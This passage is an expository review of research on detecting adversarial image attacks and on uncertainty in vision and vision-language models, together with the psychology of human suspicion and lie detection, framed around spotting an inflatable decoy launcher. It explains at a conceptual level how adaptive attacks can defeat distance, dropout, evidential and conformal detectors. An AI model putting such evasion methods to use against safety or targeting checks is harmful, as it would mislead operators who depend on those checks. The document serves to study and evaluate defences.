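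Weak testing has misled this field for years. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, write that researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against small changes to an input, but only a handful have lived up to their claims. A network can look robust because a weak attack failed to find a successful alteration that exists. Carlini and Wagner found in their own tests that the most obvious way to aim an attack at a detector often failed where a better-chosen one succeeded. Even a test labelled "adaptive" can therefore overstate a defence's robustness.

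### Distance from the training data

A late layer of an image classifier typically summarises a picture as a list of a few hundred numbers, and pictures of the same kind of object tend to produce similar lists. A distance detector records the centre and spread of these lists for each category in the training data, then measures how far a new picture's list lies from the nearest centre.

The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in units of spread. If each list had only two numbers, a and b, and they varied independently, the formula would be

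distance = √[((a − mean of a) / spread of a)² + ((b − mean of b) / spread of b)²]

Suppose trucks average 2 on the first number, with a spread of 1, and 10 on the second, with a spread of 5. A picture at (5, 10) has a distance of 3. One at (2, 15) is further from the average in raw terms but has a distance of only 1, because trucks often vary that much on the second number.

A picture of a haystack could therefore have a high distance even if softmax gives "launcher" 94%. But the list of numbers comes from the same network that the attacker is manipulating. An attack that pushes a picture deep into the "truck" category may also move its list towards the centre of that category, which makes the picture look familiar. A fully informed attacker can make sure of this by designing the attack to reduce the distance while it changes the network's answer.

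*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes distance methods as promising in controlled tests but often weaker on deeper networks and more complex images, even without such an attacker.

### Disagreement between networks or between runs

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Their predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar pictures, as do those from different sets of weights in a Bayesian model.

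Averaging the predictions of several networks hides how much they disagree. Suppose five networks each give "launcher" a 50% probability for a vehicle half hidden by trees. For an odd-looking object in a field, they give 99%, 98%, 50%, 2% and 1%. Both averages are 50%, but the networks disagree only about the second picture. Manchingal's (2025) thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning*, separates the uncertainty that comes from limited, biased or incomplete training data from the randomness that no amount of data would remove. The disagreement about the object in the field reflects the first kind of uncertainty, and an unfamiliar decoy should produce similar disagreement.

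Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar signal from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally stop using it when training ends. With Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same picture through the network many times, take the average output as the answer and use the variance as the measure of doubt:

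variance = [(output 1 − average)² + … + (output N − average)²] / N

#### The landmine classifier

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, applied this method to a classifier that sorts pictures into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They trained it on 5,208 simulated pictures and ran each test picture through it 100 times. The classifier labelled all the untouched test pictures correctly.

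They then attacked a picture of a grenade with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the whole picture in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, like the attack described in the previous section, and is usually stronger. The table shows the results, along with a noisy training picture that the classifier classified correctly.

| Picture | Limit on the change | Answer | Variance |
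|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade, untouched | none | grenade | 0.222 |
| Grenade, FGSM | 0.001 | projectile | 0.278 |
| Grenade, FGSM | 0.01 | projectile | 0.434 |
| Grenade, FGSM | 0.05 | projectile | 0.555 |
| Grenade, PGD | 0.02 | landmine | 2.454 |
| Grenade, PGD | 0.03 | landmine | 5.614 |
| Noisy training picture | none | correct | 0.839 |

The variance rose under every attack, which is what a demining team would want. But the noisy picture, which was classified correctly, had a higher variance than all three FGSM errors, so any threshold that caught those errors would also reject it. The table's results all come from one grenade picture, so they can't show how often the method would catch an attack.

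The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the PGD variance of 5.6 probably describes the raw scores. This network applies dropout only to the values entering its final layer. Doubling those values would quadruple the variance of the scores and roughly double the gaps between them, which makes softmax more confident. Part of the jump under PGD could therefore come from larger scores, with no extra doubt about which category is right.

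Neither attack tried to keep the variance low, so the experiment did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could average the attack over many random runs to lower the variance while changing the answer. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on ensembles and Arce and colleagues' attack on a small Bayesian network show that related measures of doubt can fail this way. Lekhak and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn that other attacks may not raise the variance as these did.

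### Estimating the evidence

Softmax gives the same answer when a classifier has no evidence for any category and when it has strong evidence for all of them. An evidential model tries to tell these cases apart. For each category it outputs an amount of evidence, which can't be negative, and the probabilities and the uncertainty follow from these amounts. With K categories:

total = evidence for all categories + K

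probability of a category = (evidence for it + 1) / total

uncertainty = K / total

With evidence of 27 for "launcher" and none for "truck" or "bus", the total is 30, the probability of "launcher" is 93% and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence for any category, each gets 33% and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 9 for each category, each still gets 33%, but the uncertainty is 0.1. An operator could read the second case as an unfamiliar object and the third as a conflict between strong clues.

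Because the network computes the evidence from the picture, an attacker can raise the evidence for "truck" just as they would raise a softmax score, and the uncertainty then falls.

#### AEGIS

Boughdiri and colleagues use an evidential model as the last of three stages in a detector named AEGIS. First, a network trained on attacked pictures labels each picture as clean or as one of five types of attack. Next, the system makes ten altered versions of the picture by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and computes five measures of how much the classifier's answers and internal values change. The evidential model turns those measures into a verdict and an uncertainty score, and an operator can set the score above which the system rejects the picture.

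They tested it on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. The AUROC for telling clean pictures from attacked ones was 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD, which both make faint changes across the picture. It was lower for other kinds of attack: 0.910 for patches that heavily alter one small region, 0.894 for changes to an object's texture or material, and 0.883 for rotations and warps. Replacing the evidential stage with softmax lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.858, so the evidential stage seems to help.

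AEGIS also did fairly well on attacks it wasn't trained on. It scored 0.865 on PGD combined with rotation and scaling, and between about 0.84 and 0.86 on several other standard attacks. These results are useful against an opponent who uses an existing attack.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the classifier, but Boughdiri and colleagues report no attack that also tried to get past AEGIS. A detector that catches attacks new to it may still miss one designed to beat it. The second stage depends on attacked pictures being unstable, and Kalita and Singh's informed attacker removed that instability while still changing most answers. AEGIS measures more kinds of instability and adds two other stages, which may make an informed attack harder. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

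### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked pictures correctly. At each step, a program alters the training pictures to fool the current network, and training then adjusts the network's weights so that it classifies the altered copies correctly. The program creates new attacks as the network changes, so they remain targeted at its current weaknesses. In 2021 Tramèr, whose proof comes later in this section, described adversarial training as the only defence found by experiment that had held up over time.

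Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but the errors that remain may still be confident. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six established versions of it on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. With basic training pictures, the six networks classified about 85% of untouched pictures correctly and between 50% and 56% of attacked ones. The networks that were hardest to fool were not reliably the best at ranking their own answers by how likely they were to be correct.

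If an operator accepted a 5% error rate, three of the established networks could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of the attacked pictures. The network that managed 23% had classified about 55% of the pictures correctly, so it could have answered about 58% if its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. Most of its correct answers were unusable because its confidence didn't separate the two well enough.

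Sournac and colleagues' method combines adversarial training with an evidential model. During training, the attack is designed to distort the evidence as much as possible, and the network learns to keep the evidence on the attacked picture close to that on the original. They score the method by the share of all pictures that get a wrong answer and still pass the confidence check, averaged over every possible threshold. Averaged over untouched and attacked pictures, this share fell to 6.5%, compared with 7.7% for the best-balanced established method. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.8%.

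These gains are real but small, and they were about as large on the harder pictures of Tiny ImageNet. In one training set-up there, the new method averaged 36.6% accuracy, against 34.8% for a strong rival, and its share of accepted errors was 24.3%, against 25.9%. Most of that improvement came from untouched pictures. On attacked pictures, accuracy was 19.0% against 18.5%, and the share of accepted errors was 33.2% against 33.9%.

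The test attacker had full access to the network but tried only to change its answers. Sournac and colleagues report no test attack that tried to lower the uncertainty score, even though they used an attack on the evidence in training. Their results suggest that this omission matters, because the attack that changes the most answers isn't necessarily the one that most weakens the uncertainty score. A 100-step PGD attack changed fewer answers than AutoAttack, and accuracy on attacked pictures was about four points higher under PGD for the two methods where they compare the attacks. Yet accepted errors were more common under PGD for all seven methods, in both training set-ups they checked. For the strong rival in one set-up, the share was 14.1% under PGD and 12.1% under AutoAttack.

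### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction represents doubt by returning several answers. Engineers start with a classifier and a set of labeled pictures that were not used to train it. Suppose they have 999 such pictures and want the returned set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. They look up the softmax share that each picture's right category received, sort these shares from highest to lowest, and take the 900th. If that share is 20%, the system will return every category that receives a share of at least 20% on a new picture.

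A picture scored 94% for "launcher" then gets the set {launcher}. A picture scored 48% each for "launcher" and "truck" gets {launcher, truck}, so an operator can see that the classification is uncertain.

The 90% guarantee holds however the classifier works, even if its softmax shares are badly calibrated. But it requires new pictures to come from the same source as the 999, and an attacker breaks that condition. When the attack in the previous section raised "truck" to 99.5%, the conformal set would have been {truck}, a single wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

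The guarantee is also an average over pictures, so even without an attack, the 10% of failures could all involve one rare kind of vehicle. Sournac and colleagues note that attacks can make conformal and distance methods unreliable, and that other researchers have responded with versions meant to withstand bounded changes. Those versions have to allow for the worst change within the limit, so they tend to return larger sets.

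### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detecting an attack and resisting it is much smaller than it looks. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with a picture, while a robust classifier has to identify the supposed truck as a launcher.

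In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject a picture. It is robust on a picture if it labels the untouched version correctly and, for every altered version within a chosen distance, either gives the right label or rejects. Suppose a detector is robust when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 levels. Tramèr uses it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust to changes of up to 4 levels:

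1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all the pictures within 4 levels for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because the untouched original lies within 4 levels of the attacked picture and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another picture first, the label is still correct. That picture is within 4 levels of the attacked picture and so within 8 levels of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label.

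Nobody could run this classifier, because its search could cover about 10^2931 pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to nine settings within 4 levels of the original.

A similar argument works in reverse, turning a robust classifier into a detector. If the classifier is robust to 4 levels, the detector can reject any picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within 4 levels. Suppose an attacked picture lies 8 levels from the original and gets the wrong label. The robust classifier correctly labels a picture halfway between the two, so the attacked picture has a differently labelled neighbour and the detector rejects it. The detector also rejects untouched pictures on which the classifier isn't robust.

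#### What the proof implies

Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For example, a detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 levels implies a classifier that is robust on 90% at 4 levels. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data managed about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later tests completely broke many of the 14.

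Tramèr argues that the classifier he constructs from a detector would be a breakthrough even though nobody could run it. He says that researchers know of no way to gain robustness from extra computing when a classifier is used, and that the evidence points to a shortage of training data as the limit. His construction needs no more data than the detector did. This is a good reason to distrust a surprising claim about a detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector can't exist.

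The proof does not rule out progress. Better robust classifiers would yield better detectors, and the option to reject an input may still double the size of attack that a system can withstand. Detectors that need little computation can also catch attackers who don't know about them.

The proof also applies only to small changes to pictures that the system would otherwise classify correctly. A photograph of an inflatable launcher in a field differs from one of the empty field by more than 8 levels, so the proof does not rule out a detector that recognises decoys or other objects outside its categories.

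### Models that can state their confidence

A vision-language model can state how sure it is of its answer if the user asks. An engineer with access to the model's internals can instead average the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text in the answer. These two measures of confidence can differ a lot.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared such methods in two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. Each model identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of image damage, including blur, glare, compression and darkness, at three levels of severity.

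Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Under strong glare it made 13 errors, and its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for its stated confidence. With a severe loss of resolution it made eight errors, and the figures were 0.95 and 0.50. (The results on undamaged photographs are less useful, because Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 right and the AUROC there depends on a single mistake.)

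SmolVLM rarely stated a usable confidence figure. In a short pilot, the best of three ways of asking for one worked in only one attempt out of five. Its internal confidence, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, was a weaker signal than Qwen2-VL's.

On severely darkened images, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. Retuning the temperature on undamaged photographs raised the calibration error on these images from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, because a confidence threshold applied afterwards would let most of these errors through.

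This study did not include attacks on the models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access can corrupt internal confidence too, so the advantage of internal over stated confidence on blurred photographs may not hold for doctored ones.

#### Training a model to state better confidence

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) make the best case that training can fix a model's stated confidence. Their model describes the picture and rates its confidence in what it sees, then reasons about the question and rates its confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is closer to the lower one. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6.

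During training, the model gets one point for a right answer and loses the square of the gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%, so the model scores higher by lowering its confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

Training the visual rating is harder because the data contains no labels for whether the model saw the picture correctly. As a substitute, Xiao and colleagues hide 80% of the picture and measure how much the model's word probabilities change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They combine this measure with how concentrated the probabilities are on particular words, and train the visual rating to match the combined score.

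Across thirteen sets of questions, the average calibration error of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Accuracy also rose from 52% to 73%, which alone would shrink the error of an overconfident model. The rise in AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763 is better evidence of improvement, because it means confidence became more useful for picking out wrong answers. The strongest rival method reached an AUROC of 0.694. The improvement was uneven, and the calibration error was still 0.335 on one difficult set of university-level questions.

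Xiao and colleagues tested ordinary questions, none meant to deceive. A doctored picture could score high on their measure of visual certainty, because the model's description would depend on the picture and the model might favour particular words as strongly as it would for a genuine one.

#### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same trained models' confidence depends on their reasoning. They measured each model's confidence just before phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and again after the sentence that followed. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 49.0% for the VL-Calibration version. Neither model became systematically less confident after expressing doubt.

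Yang and colleagues also blocked the model's access to its own reasoning before it gave a confidence rating, which should lower the confidence of a model that relies on that reasoning. Confidence fell by 0.043 on average in the model without calibration training, but rose by 0.012 in the VL-Calibration model. The small rise may partly be a side effect of the method, because blocking all the reasoning puts a model in a situation that never occurred in training. In a further test, they inserted a single mistake into the description, the reasoning or the answer. This lowered confidence by only about 0.05, with or without calibration training.

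The VL-Calibration model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in this study, with an average AUROC of 0.764. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve low calibration error by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty, without checking its work on the current question. That would be useful on ordinary questions but much less so against deception, because a false detail in a picture can cause the model to get an easy question wrong without making the question look harder.

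None of these three studies tested a model larger than 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Ferdous describes an earlier study by Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) of three much larger models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The models remained overconfident on noisy, blurred and compressed pictures, and were better calibrated when they refused to answer more often. Those models are now several generations old, and the researchers could test only stated confidence because they had no access to the models' internal probabilities. Ferdous considers the most interesting open question to be whether the gap between stated and internal confidence narrows in larger models.

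## How people come to suspect that something is wrong

People usually accept what they see or hear, and start to consider deception only when something prompts them. A detector such as AEGIS, by contrast, checks every picture it receives.

### Belief as the default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion. Usually, he argues, the possibility of a lie doesn't even come to mind. He thinks this default serves people well, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves them open to the occasional liar.

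A motive to lie, a nervous manner, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from someone else can trigger a person's suspicion. If the trigger is strong enough, the person recalls or looks for evidence and then judges whether the message is honest. They may still decide that it is. In Levine's first experiment on deception, published with McCornack in 1990, even participants the researchers had deliberately made suspicious leaned towards answering "true". Levine has never found the opposite bias in his own data.

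That experiment concerned people who were already thinking about lies, so it can't show what happens before something triggers suspicion. The truth-default is hard to test because asking "is this person lying?" puts the idea of a lie in the participant's head. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) argues that without such a question, people catch almost no lies as they hear them. In *Documenting the Truth-Default*, Clare (2019) reported that people seldom assess truthfulness unprompted.

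When Pehlivanoglu and colleagues asked participants to rate faces from fake to real, the question itself gave them a reason to suspect fakes. Such tests probably overstate how often an operator would notice a fake during ordinary work, which matters when comparing people with classifiers.

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, doubts that belief is a default. He points out that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that precedes a judgment of "lie" can be counted as a trigger afterwards, which makes the theory hard to test. He also cites experiments in which people who expected lies leaned towards disbelief as quickly and easily as others leaned towards belief. If the mind always started from belief, disbelief should take extra time or effort. The investigators in Meissner and Kassin's study, who readily answered "deceit", also fit his account.

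Street proposes that people combine evidence about a statement, such as a confession, with general knowledge, such as "salespeople often lie to me". When the evidence is weak, they rely more on general knowledge, so the usual bias towards belief is a sensible guess if most statements are true. *The Source of the Truth Bias* offers another explanation. In three experiments, thinking time didn't account for the decline in the bias, and a fourth suggested that people lean towards belief when a statement seems consistent with itself.

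The two theories differ on an analyst who has spent months looking at decoys. On Street's account, she would lean towards "fake" as soon as she opened a new picture. On Levine's, she would still need a trigger, although her experience might supply one quickly. Under both theories, an analyst with no reason to expect decoys will usually take the vehicle for what it appears to be.

Most of this evidence comes from people judging what other people say, so applying it to pictures of vehicles is an inference. Levine (2026) extends the theory to machine output in *Automated Trust*, which begins with students who used references that an AI system had hallucinated. Levine argues that people don't consider whether such information is true unless a trigger prompts them to.

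### What suspicion consists of

*The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) reviewed work from psychology, management, marketing and several other fields to define suspicion, and many Air Force studies now use its definition. Under that definition, a person is suspicious only when they are uncertain, are actively thinking about alternatives and think someone may mean harm, all at the same time.

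Uncertainty alone is much more common. Strang (2020), in *Recognizing Potential Cyberspace Warriors through the Use of Suspicion Propensity Index*, gives the example of someone who is unsure what a program will do because they were never trained on it. That person has no reason to think anyone has tampered with the program.

A person who distrusts a source expects it to mislead them and can be quite certain of this, while a suspicious person hasn't decided yet. Bobko and colleagues suggest that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. By their definition, the detective in the first section who calls every confession false, and feels sure each time, is distrustful. He would become suspicious only if he started to wonder whether a particular confession might be true.

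*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), the final report of an Air Force research programme, includes a questionnaire that distinguishes trust, suspicion and paranoia. Respondents imagine that their computer has slowed down during a search. A trusting person carries on, thinking it's probably nothing. A suspicious person tries to think of reasons for the delay, or worries that someone is hacking the computer. A paranoid person is certain that something is very wrong and shuts the computer down at once. The trusting and paranoid people have both made up their minds, so neither has much reason to look for more information.

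#### What raises it and what follows

Bobko and colleagues describe suspicion as a process that starts with cues. In Strang's account of their model, these include missing information, a system that behaves unexpectedly, and interface features such as poor video or slow responses. How a person interprets the cues depends on their past experience, general readiness to trust and spare mental capacity. A suspicious person then searches for information, compares explanations and tries to predict what will happen next.

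Calhoun and colleagues tested some of these causes on 261 students who chose routes for a simulated military convoy. On each trial, the student saw a map with three routes, received a recommendation from an automated adviser, picked a route and found out how good it was. The researchers had warned everyone that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser. For one group the adviser always recommended the best route, for another it always recommended the worst, and for a third the quality of its recommendations varied. Some students also had to calculate fuel needs by hand, choose within 15 seconds, or do both.

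The adviser that was always wrong aroused the most suspicion. The researchers had expected the unpredictable adviser to arouse the most, because their definition of suspicion includes uncertainty, but poor results seem to have mattered more than unpredictable ones. The differences between the three advisers accounted for about 5% of the variation in students' overall suspicion and 11% of the variation in how much they suspected malice.

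This is a problem for anyone relying on suspicion to catch decoys. The students could see after every trial that the advice had failed, but an analyst who labels an inflatable launcher "launcher" may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever, and the picture gives her no sign of it in the meantime. The experiment also can't show whether the students would have become suspicious unprompted, because all of them had heard the warning about hacking.

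Extra mental work lowered suspicion slightly, accounting for about 3% of the variation. It reduced the students' thinking about alternative explanations but had no significant effect on their uncertainty. A busy operator might therefore feel just as unsure as a rested one but do less to find out why. (The report is inconsistent about whether the extra work also made students less likely to suspect malice. The statistical results show no significant effect, but the discussion describes one.)

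Other people can spread suspicion. In another study from the same programme, participants watched videos of students explaining their test scores but did not know which students had cheated. The participants became more suspicious after discussing the videos, especially when someone working for the researchers joined the discussion and voiced suspicion. That effect was large, but the study had only 31 participants.

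Suspicion may also fade. Bobko and colleagues' model treats being suspicious as demanding, and in preliminary findings from an experiment with 370 participants, suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. An operator who becomes suspicious at the start of a shift may not stay suspicious until the end.

Long experience goes with higher suspicion in at least one military job. Strang compared cyber operators, who averaged almost 23 years in the field, with airmen who had no cyber experience. The operators scored higher on suspicion, and in both groups the more suspicious people did better on a questionnaire about a cyber mission. Strang takes this as evidence that operators become more suspicious over time. But she didn't follow the same people through their careers, so suspicious people may instead have been more likely to stay in the job.

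*Examination of the role of dispositional and state suspicion in deceptive ratings* notes that once people are suspicious, they are more likely to judge that others are lying. This doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Stel and van Dijk (2021) report in *Response* that participants they had made distrustful judged truths and lies less accurately.

### Clues from outside the picture

People detect deception better when they can check a claim against what they know. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to learn about the case before the interview, to ask whether each detail fits the known facts, and to ignore nervousness, eye contact and similar behaviour. He argues that a statement's plausibility changes as the listener learns more.

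Street describes two experiments in which knowing the context helped people detect lies. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) found that people were better at detecting lies about a crime when they knew facts such as where it happened and what the thief took, but only if the researchers encouraged them to use those facts. Bond and colleagues (2013) found that people were almost perfectly accurate when they knew the motive behind a statement. Street notes that such decisive clues are rare in ordinary life.

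An ordinary image classifier uses only the pixels in an image. It can't take into account who would benefit from the label "launcher", what other signs a launcher should produce, or how the picture reached it.

#### A parked vehicle

Suppose a classifier assigns a 94% probability to "launcher" for a vehicle at the edge of a field. An analyst notices that no tracks lead to it, its engine is cold and no crew is in sight. Each of these has an innocent explanation, since the ground may be hard, the engine may have been off for hours and the crew may be asleep among the trees. But she would also expect all three if someone had carried an inflatable launcher into the field.

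How much these clues should count depends on how much more common they are with decoys than with real launchers. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Clue | Share of decoys | Share of real parked launchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracks | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Cold engine | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| No crew in sight | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

If one in five such vehicles is a decoy, the odds of a decoy before she considers the clues are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule says to multiply those odds by the three ratios:

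odds of a decoy = 1/4 × 4 × 1.9 × 1.5 = 2.85

That is a probability of 74%. The vehicle still looks exactly like a launcher, so the classifier's 94% hasn't changed.

The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, but one cause can produce several of them. Suppose the analyst learns that the vehicle arrived before last night's heavy rain. The rain would have washed away even a real launcher's tracks, and its engine would have cooled by now, so those two clues no longer favour a decoy. Only the missing crew still does, and the probability of a decoy falls to 27%. An analyst who treated the three clues as independent would have been far too sure that the launcher was a decoy.

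So far the analyst has only found the vehicle puzzling, and an abandoned truck could be puzzling in the same way. She becomes suspicious in Bobko and colleagues' sense when she considers that the enemy would gain if her side wasted a missile on this field. Her suspicion can grow if the vehicle appeared in the open just before a satellite pass that the enemy could predict, or if the only picture of it came from an anonymous account. But the enemy may expect this reasoning and make a real launcher look abandoned.

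#### Which clues a machine could use

A machine can use several of these clues without modeling an enemy. A thermal camera can measure the engine's temperature, and a program can compare new pictures with older ones to look for tracks or determine when the vehicle arrived. A system that combined these checks could flag a "launcher" with a cold engine and no tracks if its designers had programmed or trained it to make the comparison.

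Judging motive and timing requires more general knowledge. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, could take in the pictures, the weather record, the satellite timetable and intelligence reports, then list both innocent and hostile explanations. Someone would still have to give it that information or let it search. Yang and colleagues' tests of small models suggest that listing explanations wouldn't guarantee that its confidence fell by the right amount.

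More sensors also give the enemy more to fake. A heater could warm the decoy and a truck could leave tracks beside it. Adding these clues makes the deception more expensive and gives the enemy more chances to make a mistake, but a system that relies on them could become more confident that the decoy is real.

### Why suspicion fails to start

An analyst may know all this and still not notice the decoy, particularly if she rarely sees one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first visual search experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the proportion of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%.

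Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than when reading the set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and drivers, and describes the effect as stubborn.

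In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted towards answering "no target" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects, didn't change significantly.

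Searchers also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, so they can miss clues that would have made them suspicious. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes eye-tracking studies in which radiologists missed cancers, more than a third of them because they never looked directly at the area around the cancer.

The 1.8 figure is probably too high for military work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and analysts rarely get such quick feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals favored striking results. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and apply a category more loosely as it becomes rare. But the mammogram study suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory, since radiologists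 don't learn the right answer after every scan either.

The effect should weaken as decoys become common, because Caruso and colleagues found smaller shifts when the difference in prevalence was smaller. An enemy's first few decoys would then be the most likely to pass as real. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold doesn't become less likely to flag a decoy after a long run of real vehicles, although it may be no better than a person at recognising one.

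People also miss things when they are looking for something else. *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who looks for pneumonia on a scan and misses a broken rib. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* found that targets defined only by a broad category were easier to miss than specific ones. An analyst counting launchers has a specific target, while "anything that looks wrong" is a very broad category. She could correctly count the vehicle as launcher-shaped and never look for its tracks.

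A deception that fits expectations is even harder to notice, because there is no mismatch to prompt suspicion. In another article, Levine (2022) argues that people are more likely to accept implausible false information when it agrees with their beliefs, when it fits with their social circle, and when they have met it repeatedly. He was writing about political misinformation, but the same could happen in an intelligence unit. If a report has predicted launchers in a valley, a decoy there seems to confirm it, and three pictures of that decoy can look like three confirmations. An analyst who expected a launcher may also assume that rain washed away its tracks, without checking when the vehicle arrived.

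## Whether people's confidence falls when they are deceived

An analyst who mistakes an inflatable launcher for a real one might still be less confident than usual, even if she never suspects a decoy. If so, a colleague could find some of her mistakes by rechecking her least confident answers. People's confidence follows their accuracy fairly well when they make simple visual judgments, but hardly at all when they judge whether someone is lying. In one experiment with false feedback, people were right less often when they were sure than when they were unsure.

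### Separating confidence from skill

The simplest way to measure how well a person's confidence follows their accuracy is to correlate the two across many judgments. *The future of metacognition research* notes, however, that this correlation also changes with the person's skill at the task and their tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. AUROC also changes with skill.

The correction that Fleming and Lau favour is named the M-ratio. It divides meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings, by the person's actual d′:

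M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose an analyst sorts pictures into decoys and real launchers with a d′ of 1, so she is right 69% of the time, and she feels sure of about a third of her answers. If her confidence used all her evidence, she would be right 83% of the time when sure and 62% when unsure. But she is right 76% of the time when sure and 65% when unsure. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.5 would give confidence ratings this uninformative, so her meta-d′ is 0.5. Dividing that by her d′ of 1 gives an M-ratio of 0.5.

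Meta-d′ alone doesn't remove the effect of skill, because someone who sees the pictures better also has better evidence about which of her answers are right. Dividing it by d′ is meant to remove that effect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large data sets and found none that was perfect. Many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave the same person rather different scores on a retest. An air force would therefore struggle to use a single test to identify the analysts who know when they are wrong.

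Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024) note in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* that confidence and accuracy usually go closely together in simple visual tasks, though their own task is much harder. The link also appears in some tasks closer to police work. In *Child witness expressions of certainty are informative*, 2,205 children watched a person in a video and then tried to identify them in a line-up. From the age of ten, confidence was strongly related to accuracy. Nobody in the line-up was trying to mislead the children about what they had seen, so people's poor record with lies can't come from a general inability to judge their own answers.

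### Judging lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 documents covering 24,483 people who had judged whether others were lying. On average, people judged 54% of statements correctly, including 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Their average d′ was 0.24. The standard figure for the correlation between confidence and accuracy comes from DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*. They found an average correlation of 0.04 across 18 samples, which was not significantly different from zero. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022), in *The confidence-accuracy relation*, later applied several measures in a re-analysis of 12 studies with 2,817 participants and found no relation in any of them.

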